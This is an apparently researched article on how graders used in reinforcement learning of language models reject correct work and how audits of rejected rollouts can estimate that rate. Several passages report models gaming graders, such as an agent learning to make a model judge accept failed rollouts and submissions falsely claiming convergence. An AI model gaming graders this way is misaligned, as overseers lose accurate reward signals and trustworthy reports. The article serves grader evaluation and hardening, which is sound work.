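# Estimating how often a grader rejects correct work, by auditing rejected rollouts

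## How a grader comes to reject correct work, and why the loss goes unseen

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make attempts similar to those that scored well more likely. Developers of large language models use it for mathematics, programming and other work whose result a machine can check. A rollout is one complete attempt at a training problem. The grader is the program or model that sets the rollout's reward by accepting or rejecting it, and is often called a "verifier" in the literature.

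A grader can accept an incorrect rollout, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. False positives are better known, since a model in training tends to repeat whatever earns reward, deserved or not. False negatives are harder to notice because a wrongly rejected rollout looks like the ordinary failures around it. To estimate how many there are, someone has to check a sample of the rejected rollouts by some means other than the grader. Such an audit matters most just after developers have tightened a grader to block an exploit, when false negatives may have increased unnoticed.

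### What a grader does

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, sorts graders into three families. An answer checker compares the final answer with a reference answer. A test suite runs the submitted program and checks what it does. A model judge is a language model that reads the response and gives a verdict.

Answer checkers look like the safest of these graders, and they show most simply how correct work gets rejected. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) explains that a checker extracts a piece of text from the response, normalises it, and compares the result with the reference under some notion of equivalence. Suppose the reference answer is 1/3 and the model solves the problem correctly but writes 12/36, an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025).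 If the checker extracts the answer correctly but doesn't reduce fractions and compares the two answers as strings, the reward is zero. Whether this happens depends on the software. Xin tested two checkers on 2,062 unreduced fractions. One, which is widely used, accepted them all, while the other crashed or otherwise failed to return a verdict on every one.

Calling 12/36 correct assumes that the problem didn't ask for lowest terms. If it did, the checker was right to reject the answer. Gupta and Joshi make a similar point about reasoning, that developers who want valid arguments as well as right answers should count a right answer from flawed steps as incorrect. Any count of false negatives depends on a decision like this about what is correct.

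Gupta and Joshi found that answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct work, whereas test suites and model judges mostly err by accepting incorrect work. These tendencies are loose, and one model-based grader in their survey accepted 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends more on what a grader checks and who built it than on its type.

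### The comparison within a group

What a false negative does to training depends on how the trainer uses the reward. A common method is group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model produces several rollouts of the same problem, a rollout group, and the grader gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's own reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation:

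advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes a rollout with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. If the grader accepts two of eight rollouts, the mean reward is 0.25. Each accepted rollout is 0.75 above the mean and each rejected one is 0.25 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with others to the same prompt.

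A group with identical rewards therefore produces no reward-driven update. If the grader rejects all eight rollouts, the mean reward is zero and so is every rollout's difference from it. The differences are also zero if the grader accepts all eight. *ExTra* (2026) contains a short proof, with the proviso that any separate penalty for drifting away from a reference model still acts. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), Bay and Yearick show that if the grader accepts k rollouts out of G, the strength of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, which is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when it is unanimous. From the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems (a solve rate is the share of a problem's rollouts that the grader accepts), they calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous.

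If the 12/36 rollout is the only correct one in a group of eight, rejecting it leaves eight rewards of zero, and the one success on a hard problem contributes nothing to training. If another rollout also solved the problem but wrote 1/3, the group's mean reward is 0.125. The rollout that wrote 1/3 is 0.875 above the mean, and the one that wrote 12/36 is 0.125 below it, the same as the six wrong rollouts. Training then makes a correct solution less likely, along with the mistakes.

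Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, saw the all-zero case happen on a large scale. They trained models on difficult mathematics problems with eight rollouts each and had language models re-check the grader's verdicts. Early in training the grader found no correct rollout at all for 50% of the problems; on re-checking, the figure was 35%. So for something like 15 problems in every 100 the trainer had a row of zeros where there was in fact a success to learn from. (What this costs the finished model is a further question, and needs training experiments.)

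When every rollout in a group scores zero, the reward log does not show why. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using model judges to investigate such groups. The candidate explanations were genuine difficulty, underspecified requirements, a broken environment and a grading failure.

### Why developers patch graders, and what a patch can take with it

A grader tends to start rejecting correct work as a side effect of attempts to reduce false positives. There is good reason to reduce them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) points out that when a test suite accepts code that does not solve the problem, training rewards the wrong behaviour. Models have many opportunities to exploit such errors. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) instructed three leading models to earn full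 marks on 1,968 command-line tasks without doing the work, and the models succeeded on 323 (16%).

Models also find exploits without such instruction. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for language-model agents, describes a training run in which the benchmark's grader supplied the rewards. The agent learned to produce output that made the model judge inside the grader accept failed rollouts. The developers then added a check on the style of the output, and the exploit stopped working in follow-up experiments. This is a typical grader patch, a change to the grader that is usually made to block a known exploit.

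Whoever patches a grader to stop cheating has seen a few examples of cheating but has to guess at the full range of honest work. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that asked for repairs to a faulty logistic regression, a standard statistical model. Some submissions had passed by merely declaring that the fitting procedure had converged. The patch added tests that compared each submission's gradients with reference gradients. These tests stopped the false declarations, but they also rejected honest solutions that changed the objective, for instance by adding regularisation, a common way to reduce overfitting. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* that patches blocking exploits can exclude legitimate solutions or change the task.

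An obvious precaution is to run the patched grader on the reference solution, which the task's author supplies as correct. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark, did this. It added a new check after each successful attack on its graders, and tested the check on the attack and on the reference solutions. This catches gross errors, but a reference solution covers only one way to solve a task that may have many.

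Zhong and colleagues encountered this problem on KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast code for graphics processors. Gemini 3 Flash both attacked the grader and patched it, and the reference solution was the only honest work used to test each patch. That solution did not use PyTorch's standard function for loading custom code, although the task instructions showed the function, so it still passed when the patches blocked the function along with the exploits. Before the patches, the grader accepted 98% of honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90% of those by Claude Opus 4.7. Under the final patched grader, both figures were 0%. The success rate of Gemini's attacks that followed publicly reported exploits also fell, from 62% to 0%. When the researchers had the two over-broad defences relaxed, honest attempts passed at their old rates or slightly better and the attacks stayed at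 0%, so rejecting the honest work had added no protection against the attacks they tried.

### Four cells and two rates

Every graded rollout is either correct or incorrect, and the grader either accepts or rejects it. The table below sorts 1,000 rollouts into the four resulting groups, using counts invented for illustration.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rollout | 340 | 60 (false negatives) | 400 |
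| Incorrect rollout | 30 (false positives) | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 370 | 630 | 1,000 |

The false-negative rate is the share of correct rollouts that the grader rejects, here 60 out of 400, or 15%. Cai and colleagues define it formally as the probability of a zero reward given that the response is correct. The correct share of rejects is the share of rejected rollouts that are correct, here 60 out of 630, or 9.5%. Both fractions have the same 60 rollouts in the numerator, which is presumably why people mix them up.

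The correct share of rejects can be very different from the false-negative rate. Suppose the same grader, which rejects 15% of correct work and accepts 5% of incorrect work, is used on easier problems, so that 900 of the 1,000 rollouts are correct. It now rejects 135 correct rollouts and 95 incorrect ones. The correct share of rejects rises to 59%, although the grader hasn't changed. The share will also rise as a model improves during training.

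An audit of rejects samples only from the "Grader rejects" column. The reviewer draws from the 630 rejected rollouts and finds that roughly one in ten is correct, which is an estimate of the correct share of rejects. The audit alone cannot yield a false-negative rate, because that also requires the number of correct rollouts the grader accepted, which is 340 here. The total number accepted cannot be used instead because it includes false positives.

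The best-known figure in this area has been confused with other rates. Xu and colleagues took about 226,000 responses that a rule-based grader had rejected and found that 87,000 of them, 38.5%, were correct. This is the share of rejects that were correct, and the body of their paper presents it as such. In their abstract, however, they write that over 38% of "model-generated responses" suffer from false negatives. They had generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, so the 87,000 are less than 9% of all responses. Cai and colleagues describe the finding accurately in their text, but one of their figure captions gives 38% as the rate of false negatives, and Xin, citing them, writes of "false-negative rates near 38%". The error matters because Cai and colleagues propose a correction to training that takes the false-negative rate as its input. They estimate that rate separately,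 so the caption doesn't affect their own method, but a reader who put 0.38 into the formula would probably overcorrect.

### Why a fall in reward does not settle the matter

Watching the reward is not a substitute for audits. The average reward usually drops after a patch, as one would expect if the model had been cheating and no longer can.

Suppose the patched grader accepts 340 of the 1,000 rollouts in the table, where the old one accepted 370. The average reward falls from 0.37 to 0.34, and the patched grader rejects 30 rollouts that the old one accepted. These might be the 30 false positives, in which case the patch is perfect. They might instead be 30 correct rollouts, in which case the exploit still works and the false-negative rate has risen from 15% to 22.5%. Both outcomes give the same totals, so no statistic computed from those totals alone can distinguish them. Somebody has to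 check which of the 30 rollouts were correct.

The KernelBench result is the extreme case, in which honest attempts and attacks both ended at 0%. The researchers could see this only because they had collected and scored the two kinds of submission separately. In a training run the two are mixed together, so a developer who already suspected widespread cheating could mistake the collapse in reward for a success.

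A later recovery in reward does not mean that the grader is sound. Gupta and Joshi report cases in which models learned to avoid a grader's false negatives. In one, a model answered in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English. The reward recovers, but the checker still rejects those answers.

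## From a sample of rejected rollouts to a false-negative rate

To turn the correct share of rejects into a false-negative rate, the auditor needs two counts from the training log and one more measured share. Call the number of accepted rollouts A and the number of rejected ones R. Let p be the share of accepted rollouts that are correct, and w the correct share of rejects. The grader accepted pA correct rollouts and rejected wR, so the batch holds pA + wR correct rollouts altogether, and

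false-negative rate = wR / (pA + wR)

Suppose the grader accepted 3,000 of 10,000 rollouts and rejected 7,000. A reviewer checks 200 random accepted rollouts and finds 186 correct, so p is 93% and the 3,000 accepted rollouts include about 2,790 correct ones. The reviewer then checks 200 random rejects and finds 12 correct, so w is 6% and the 7,000 rejects include about 420 correct ones. The batch therefore contains about 3,210 correct rollouts, of which the grader rejected about 420, for a false-negative rate of about 13.1%.

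The rate is more than double w because the grader rejected far more rollouts than it accepted. If the grader had accepted 7,000 rollouts and rejected 3,000, the same p and w would have given a rate of 2.7%. A 6% share of correct work among rejected rollouts can therefore be harmless or worrying, depending on what fraction of all rollouts the grader rejects.

Cai and colleagues use a version of this estimator while training is under way. At each step they send a random fraction q of the rejections to a small language model for a second opinion. They count the rejections it overturns and divide by q, which estimates the false negatives in the whole batch. Then they divide that estimate by itself plus the number of accepted rollouts, and smooth the result over successive steps. In one run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the second grader overturned 27% of the rejections it saw, at a cost of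 8,255 extra calls. (Whether it was right to is a separate matter, since model judges make errors of their own.)

Their formula leaves out p, so it assumes that every accepted rollout is correct. This makes little difference in the example, where the formula gives 420 out of 3,420, or 12.3%. But if the model had been exploiting the grader and only half of the accepted rollouts were correct, the rate would be 420 out of 1,920, or 21.9%, and the formula would still give 12.3%. Cai and colleagues intended it for rule-based answer checkers that seldom accept wrong answers. A developer who is about to patch a grader because of an exploit already knows that it accepts wrong answers, and so has to check some accepted rollouts as well.

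### Verification bias

Medical researchers met this problem earlier, when evaluating screening tests. A screening test is cheap, but a definitive examination such as a biopsy is expensive and unpleasant, so doctors mostly order it for patients whose screening result was abnormal. Calculating the screening test's accuracy from the examined patients alone then gives a distorted answer, a problem known as verification bias. Begg and Greenes proposed a widely used correction in 1983.

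Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a worked example. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. The other 400 have a normal scan, and only 40 of these have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan missed 5 of 55 cases, or 9%. If the biopsied patients in each group are typical of it, there should be about 50 cases among the 400 patients with normal scans and about 67 among the 100 with abnormal scans, so the scan missed about 50 of 117 cases, or 43%.

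This is the estimator above, with "abnormal scan" in place of "accepted" and "ill" in place of "correct". An auditor can also make the mistake of leaving out the correction. In the example of 10,000 rollouts, the reviewer found 198 correct rollouts among the 400 checked, and 12 of those 198 had been rejected. Dividing 12 by 198 gives 6.1%, less than half the corrected estimate, because the reviewer checked one in 15 accepted rollouts but only one in 35 rejected ones.

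The correction works only if nothing except the test result influenced who was examined. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a methodological review, explains that the share of ill patients among those who tested negative remains unbiased when doctors choose patients for the definitive examination on the test result alone, but not when they also use other information about the patient. A reviewer auditing a grader must therefore draw rejects at random. Starting with rejects that look promising, such as long answers or those that a second grader would have accepted, is a good way to find bugs in the grader, but it makes w too high. Multiplying that w by R then gives an error of several thousand rollouts.

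The audit also has to judge accepted and rejected rollouts by the same standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or near-normal results had the definitive X-ray examination. The researchers judged the other 74 by whether a blood clot appeared during follow-up. An audit has the same fault if someone skims the accepted rollouts to obtain p but checks the rejected ones line by line to obtain w, because "correct" then has two meanings in one formula. The developers' decision about borderline answers such as 12/36 has to apply to both groups.

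### How precise the estimate is

Twelve correct rollouts in 200 is a small count, and another random draw might have produced 8 or 17. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval. Most textbooks give the formula

w ± 1.96 √(w(1 − w)/n)

where n is the number of rollouts reviewed and w is now the share found in the sample. For 12 out of 200 it gives 2.7% to 9.3%.

This formula is unreliable for small shares, which are what an audit of rejects usually finds. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the interval really contains the true value. When the true share is 0.5%, a supposed 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with a sample of 591. With a sample of 592 the figure drops to 79.2%. They recommend replacing it, and one of the intervals they recommend is Wilson's:

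[w + z²/2n ± z √(w(1 − w)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval for 12 out of 200 runs from 3.5% to 10.2%. It extends further above 6% than below it, as it should, because the true share can be far above 6% but not far below it. Brown and colleagues favour the Wilson interval or a closely related one for samples of 40 or fewer, and found that the intervals they recommend are much alike for larger samples.

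Putting the two ends of the interval through the estimator, with p held at 93%, gives a false-negative rate between 8.0% and 20.4%. The uncertainty in p adds little to this wide range. The Wilson interval for 186 out of 200 is 88.6% to 95.8%, and moving p across that interval only changes the rate from 13.6% to 12.8%. So in a batch like this one, additional reviews should go to the rejects. Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many reviews, so reviewing 800 rejects and finding 48 correct would narrow it to between 10.3% and 16.5%.

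The precision of the estimate depends more on how many correct rejects the reviewer finds than on how many rejects they read. In Cronin and Vickers' example of 500 patients, finding two ill patients among the 40 with normal scans implies that the scan misses 23% of cases, while finding one implies 13%, so a single patient changes the verdict on the test. They contrast this with a published heart study that found 32 such patients, where finding 25 or 40 instead would have moved the result by only about three percentage points. In their simulations, checking 60% of the patients gave worse estimates than checking 10% when they arranged for the larger sample to contain hardly any missed cases. The example here, with 12 correct rejects, lies between their 500-patient example and the heart study, and one more or one fewer would move the false-negative rate by about a percentage point.

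The precision a developer needs depends on how they will use the estimate. Cai and colleagues tested this for one use, their correction for false negatives during training. They added artificial errors to the rewards at a rate of 20% and gave the correction assumed rates between 10% and 30%, and the results hardly changed. An estimated range of 8% to 20% would probably be precise enough for that correction, but it is too wide to show whether a patch has raised the rate by two points.

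### When the reviewer finds nothing

If none of the 200 rejects is correct, w is zero and so is the estimated false-negative rate, whatever A, R and p are. It would be wrong to conclude that the grader has no false negatives. Cronin and Vickers found a study of a cervical cancer test that made the equivalent mistake. The study reported that the test caught 100% of cases after correction for verification bias. This estimate was based on definitive examinations of 122 of the 435 participants, none of which found a case the test had missed. A single missed case would have lowered the estimate to 70%.

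If an auditor reviews a random sample of n rejects and finds no correct work, the result still gives an upper bound on w, the share of all rejects that are correct. The chance of drawing such a sample is (1 − w)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for w gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 200 reviews without finding correct work, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that w is below 1.5%.

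If all 200 audited rejects are properly wrong, the share of rejects that are correct is at most 1.5%. The resulting bound on the false-negative rate again depends on how many rollouts the grader accepted and rejected. In the running example, 1.5% of 7,000 rejects is 105 rollouts, so the false-negative rate is at most 3.6%. On a set of much harder problems, the grader might accept only 300 of 10,000 rollouts. If 93% of these are correct, the grader has accepted 279 correct rollouts, while 1.5% of the 9,700 rejects is about 146. The bound on the false-negative rate is then 34%, so the grader could be rejecting a third of the correct work even though the audit found no wrongly rejected rollouts.

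### Auditing only what a patch changed

Auditing 200 rejects before patching a grader and another 200 afterward almost never shows what the patch did. If the patch raises the share of rejects that are correct from 6.0% to 6.6%, the two audits will differ by 0.6 points on average, but chance typically shifts that difference by about 2.4 points in either direction.

A design that takes much less work uses rollouts the developer has already stored. The developer runs both the old and the patched grader on the same batch and compares their verdicts on each rollout. The reviewer can skip rollouts on which the graders agree, because the patch didn't change those verdicts. If the patch only makes the grader stricter, the only verdicts it changes are on newly rejected rollouts, which the old grader accepted and the patched one rejects. The reviewer samples only from these.

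Suppose the patched grader newly rejects 240 of the 3,000 rollouts that the old one accepted. The reviewer checks 120 of them at random and finds 30 correct, or 25%. The patch therefore newly rejects about 60 correct rollouts and about 180 incorrect ones. Adding the 60 to the 420 correct rollouts that the old grader already rejected raises the false-negative rate from 13.1% to 480 out of 3,210, or 15.0%.

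| | Old grader | Patched grader |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 2,790 | 2,730 |
| Correct, rejected | 420 | 480 |
| Incorrect, accepted | 210 | 30 |
| Incorrect, rejected | 6,580 | 6,760 |
| False-negative rate | 13.1% | 15.0% |
| Correct share of accepted rollouts | 93.0% | 98.9% |

The Wilson interval for 30 out of 120 is 18% to 33%, so the patch lost between about 43 and 80 correct rollouts and raised the rate by between 1.4 and 2.5 points. The true uncertainty is smaller, because the formula assumes a sample from a very large pile and the reviewer has read half of this one. These 120 reviews are therefore enough to settle a question that two audits of 200 could not. The 15.0% rate is no more certain than the 13.1% it starts from, since both include the same 420 estimated rollouts, but the estimate of 60 lost to the patch doesn't depend on them.

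In practice, newly rejected work can be more evenly split between correct and wrong than in this example. Gupta and Joshi report a case on MBPP, a collection of short Python programming problems. Researchers inspected programs that passed the original tests but failed an extended set, and found that only about half were wrong.

Some patches that close a loophole also loosen the grader elsewhere, for instance by fixing how it reads fractions. Sampling the newly accepted rollouts and applying the same arithmetic then gives the number of correct rollouts recovered. Medical statisticians have generalised the method to several tests at once. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* applies the Begg and Greenes correction to three screening tests. The method sorts subjects by their pattern of test results, uses those who were examined to estimate the share who are ill within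 each pattern, and multiplies that share by the number of subjects with the pattern. Two graders produce four patterns, and only the two on which the graders disagree give information about the patch.

If the grader uses a model judge or tests with time limits, it may return different verdicts on the same rollout from one run to the next. The developer should then run the old grader twice to see how many verdicts change without the patch. Otherwise the developer will attribute all of the 240 to the patch, even though some will be noise.

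A weakness of this design is that the stored rollouts come from the model before the patch. If the model had been using an exploit on most problems, the batch contains little honest work for the patched grader to reject, and the audit will find few losses however bad the patch is. Gathering honest attempts separately, as the KernelBench researchers did, addresses this. The model also changes once training resumes, and it may produce new kinds of correct answers that the patched grader has never graded. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs, with an interval, at the start and again at the end of training. A figure from stored rollouts would supply only the first measurement.

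### Which rejects to draw

Random sampling from all rejected rollouts is always valid, but stratified sampling can often give a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews. The auditor sorts the problems into groups, such as low and high solve rate, draws a separate random sample of rejects from each group, and weights each group's result by its number of rejects.

Suppose that 5,000 of the 7,000 rejects come from hard problems and 2,000 from easy ones. The reviewer checks 100 of each and finds 2 correct among the hard and 16 among the easy. Weighting each rate by the size of its group gives 2% of 5,000 plus 16% of 2,000, or 420 correct rollouts in 7,000, which is 6% as before. Dividing the 18 correct rollouts by the 200 reviewed would wrongly give 9%, because it treats the two groups as equally large. The weighted estimate is somewhat more precise than the earlier one, and an unstratified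 random sample would need about 270 reviews to match it.

Stratifying also gives a false-negative rate for each group, if the auditor also counts the accepted rollouts in each group. Suppose 400 of the 3,000 accepted rollouts are on hard problems and 2,600 are on easy ones, and p is 93% in both groups. On the hard problems, the grader accepted 372 correct rollouts and rejected 100, a false-negative rate of 21%. On the easy ones, it accepted 2,418 and rejected 320, a rate of 12%. The false-negative rate is higher on the hard problems even though only 2% of the rejects there are correct, compared with 16% on the easy ones. An auditor who compared only those two percentages would wrongly conclude that the rate is higher on easy problems. Studies have found that real graders' false negatives are concentrated on hard problems.

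Reading eight rejects from each of 25 problems gives the auditor less information than reading 200 rejects scattered across many problems, because rollouts of the same problem tend to have the same outcome. If the checker cannot parse the form in which a problem's answer naturally comes out, it will probably reject all the correct rollouts of that problem. Reading several rejects per problem is convenient, though, because understanding a problem takes time, and once a reviewer has understood it, checking eight rollouts takes little longer than checking one.

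Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this tendency in 24,998 groups of eight rollouts that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced on three collections of mathematics problems. The intraclass correlation of grader errors was 0.53, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.56. It would be 0 if errors fell independently on the rollouts within a group, and 1 if the grader always misjudged either all of a group's rollouts or none of them.

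Survey statisticians convert such a correlation into a design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. If the reviewer reads m rollouts per problem and the correlation is ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 8 and ρ = 0.53, the design effect is 4.7, so 200 rejects drawn as eight from each of 25 problems are worth about 200/4.7 ≈ 42 independent ones. At that effective sample size, an observed 6% has a Wilson interval of roughly 2% to 17%, and the false-negative rate could be anywhere from about 4.5% to 30%. The 3/n bound also widens, from 1.5% to 7%, when 200 clustered reviews find no correct work. Two rejects from each of 100 problems would be worth about 131 independent ones, and one from each of 200 problems would avoid the loss altogether. If the auditor takes one reject per problem, each must be weighted by the number of rejects its problem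 has, since a rollout from a problem with seven rejects represents all seven.

The figure of 0.53 is a rough guide to the correlation an audit might find, and calculations should not treat it as a constant. Xin points out that part of it may come from difficulty shared by rollouts of the same problem, and did not try to separate out that part. The correlation also varied greatly with the form of the answer. It was practically zero for answers that include a unit in words, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A partial run with a larger model gave 0.66, but that run had no confidence interval and used a compressed version of the model.

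The correlation also calls for caution because Xin computed it from rule-based graders' verdicts against reference answers, without using the human labels collected in another part of the study. It may therefore partly reflect rollouts in a group being right or wrong together, rather than the grader misjudging them together. It also covers whole groups, while an audit of rejects covers only part of each group. An auditor who has read several rejects per problem can avoid borrowing the number by resampling whole problems from the audit, with replacement, several hundred times, recalculating the false-negative rate each time, and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Xin used this technique, the bootstrap, to obtain the interval around 0.53.

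### When the reviewer makes mistakes

The analysis so far assumes that the reviewer is always right, but reviewers also make mistakes. Because correct work is rare among the rejects, even a small tendency to pass wrong rollouts greatly inflates the estimate. If 3% of the rejects are correct, a reviewer who recognises 95% of them and wrongly passes 3% of the others will pass 2.85% of all rejects correctly and another 2.91% by mistake. The resulting estimate is 5.8%, almost double the true 3%, and about half of the supposed false negatives are rollouts that the grader was right to reject.

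Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. Let s be the share of correct rejects that the reviewer recognises, f the share of incorrect ones that the reviewer wrongly passes, and w the true correct share. The share the reviewer reports is then

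reported share = s·w + f·(1 − w)

and solving for w gives

w = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

In the running example, with a reported share of 6%, s = 0.95 and f = 0.03, the corrected w is 3.3%. This lowers the estimated number of correct rollouts among the 7,000 rejects from 420 to about 228, and the false-negative rate from 13.1% to 7.6%. If the same reviewer measured p, it needs the same correction, which raises p from 93% to 97.8% and lowers the false-negative rate slightly further, to 7.2%. A 3% error rate is low for a reviewer by most standards, but here it accounts for nearly half of the original estimate.

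It is difficult to know f. The auditor can estimate it by mixing some rollouts of known status into the reviewer's pile and counting the mistakes, but such tests are usually small. Edwards and colleagues' formula for the resulting uncertainty has one term for the main sample and one for each of the reviewer's two error rates. If the 3% came from 100 rollouts known to be incorrect, it would add about as much uncertainty as sampling the 200 rejects did. The corrected share would be 3.3% with a standard error of 2.6 points, too imprecise to exclude zero.

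Their own example has the same problem. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The estimate of the test's false-positive rate came from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* adds that the confidence interval Rogan and Gladen proposed is known to perform poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Edwards and colleagues mention bootstrapping both the main sample and the validation data as an alternative.

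The correction can also produce an impossible negative share, as when the reviewer reports 6% but f is 7%. This may be due to chance in a small sample, or the reviewer's error rates may come from material unlike the rejects in the audit. A reviewer who misjudges 3% of plainly wrong answers may misjudge a much larger share of the nearly right ones that are common among rejects. Edwards and colleagues regard the lack of suitable information about error rates as perhaps the largest barrier to using the method.

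In an audit of this size, a second, slower check of only the rollouts that the reviewer called correct removes most of the inflation in the estimate. The reviewer called 12 of the 200 rejects correct, and any wrongly passed rollouts must be among those 12, so the second check covers only 6% as many rollouts as repeating the audit would. It misses any correct rollouts that the reviewer failed to recognise among the other 188, but with s at 95% and w at 3%, the expected number of those is less than one.

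## Human review of failed attempts

A reviewer can see in seconds that 12/36 equals 1/3. Judging a rejected change to a large program takes far longer, because the reviewer has to understand the program, the request and the tests before deciding whether the tests were fair. The best-documented human reviews cover programming tasks. They come from benchmarks rather than training runs, although both use similar test suites as graders. The largest reviews count faulty tasks rather than wrongly rejected rollouts.

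### Counting flawed tasks

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a reported problem and the code from before the fix. The grader then runs tests the model has not seen. Some fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed, and the rest check that other functions still work. Many of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each task, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the 500 as a more reliable version.

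Three reviewers per task still missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a further review of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers judged each task independently, and another team re-checked any fault an engineer raised. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had material faults in their tests or descriptions.

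In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests enforced implementation details that weren't in the description. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which appears nowhere in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails with an import error. In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests checked for features that nobody had requested. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug in a function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three bugs. Models often fixed the described bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks (5.1%) had other faults.

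That makes 82 faulty tasks in total, or 16% of the 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%, or 25 to 50 tasks. OpenAI's figure is higher even though OpenAI reports no review of the other 362 tasks, some of which may also be faulty.

We can infer little from the 82 tasks about how many correct rollouts the grader rejected, because a faulty test may reject every correct solution to its task or only a few. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each of the 500 tasks, and the grader rightly accepts 3,000 of the 4,000 rollouts, none of them on the 82 faulty tasks. The grader has then rejected all 656 rollouts on those tasks. If all 656 were correct and there were no false negatives elsewhere, the false-negative rate would be 656 out of 3,656, or 18%. If only one in ten was correct, the rate would be about 2%.

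A faulty test does not always stop a model from passing. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included, from memory, the software version that had introduced it. Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, which accompanies an interview with two OpenAI researchers, overstates the finding when it calls more than 60% of the remaining problems unsolvable. If a model passes an unfair test from memory, an audit of that model's failures will not find the fault.

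OpenAI had advised other developers to move to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, withdrew that advice. An automatic screen had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. Software agents investigated each flagged task several times, with access to its code and environment, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their verdicts identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

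Some of the broken tasks reject correct work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, in which the description specified one space and the hidden test required two. A model that followed the instructions would fail. Other tasks have tests so weak that incomplete work passes. For 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, the engineers chose this as the main fault more often than any other. If those are all among the 249, the main fault in the remaining 180 or so, a quarter of the benchmark, could make the tests reject a correct solution.

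The Decoder also reports that the two reviews agreed in 74% of cases, but OpenAI uses that figure more narrowly, for how often the engineers' judgments overlapped with the categories of fault that the agents had flagged, such as "overly strict tests". OpenAI does not give the rate of agreement on whether a task was broken, but the totals limit what it could be. At least 163 tasks must be on both lists (200 + 249 − 286 = 163), and at most 200 can be, so the reviews agreed on whether a task was broken in between 57% and 83% of cases.

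OpenAI takes the difference between the two counts as a sign that the agents were conservative, but it's also possible that the engineers were too severe. The agents could inspect the surrounding code, which sometimes settles a question that the description leaves open, whereas the engineers formed their first judgment from the description, the tests and the reference solution. The human count also leaves the status of the other 37 flagged tasks unclear, because OpenAI says that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task. Severity ratings may explain this.

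OpenAI does not report reviewing any of the 445 tasks that the screen did not flag, so readers cannot tell from its figures how many broken tasks the screen missed. If the engineers had read a random sample of 60 unflagged tasks and found no faults, they could have said with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the 445, or 22 tasks, were broken.

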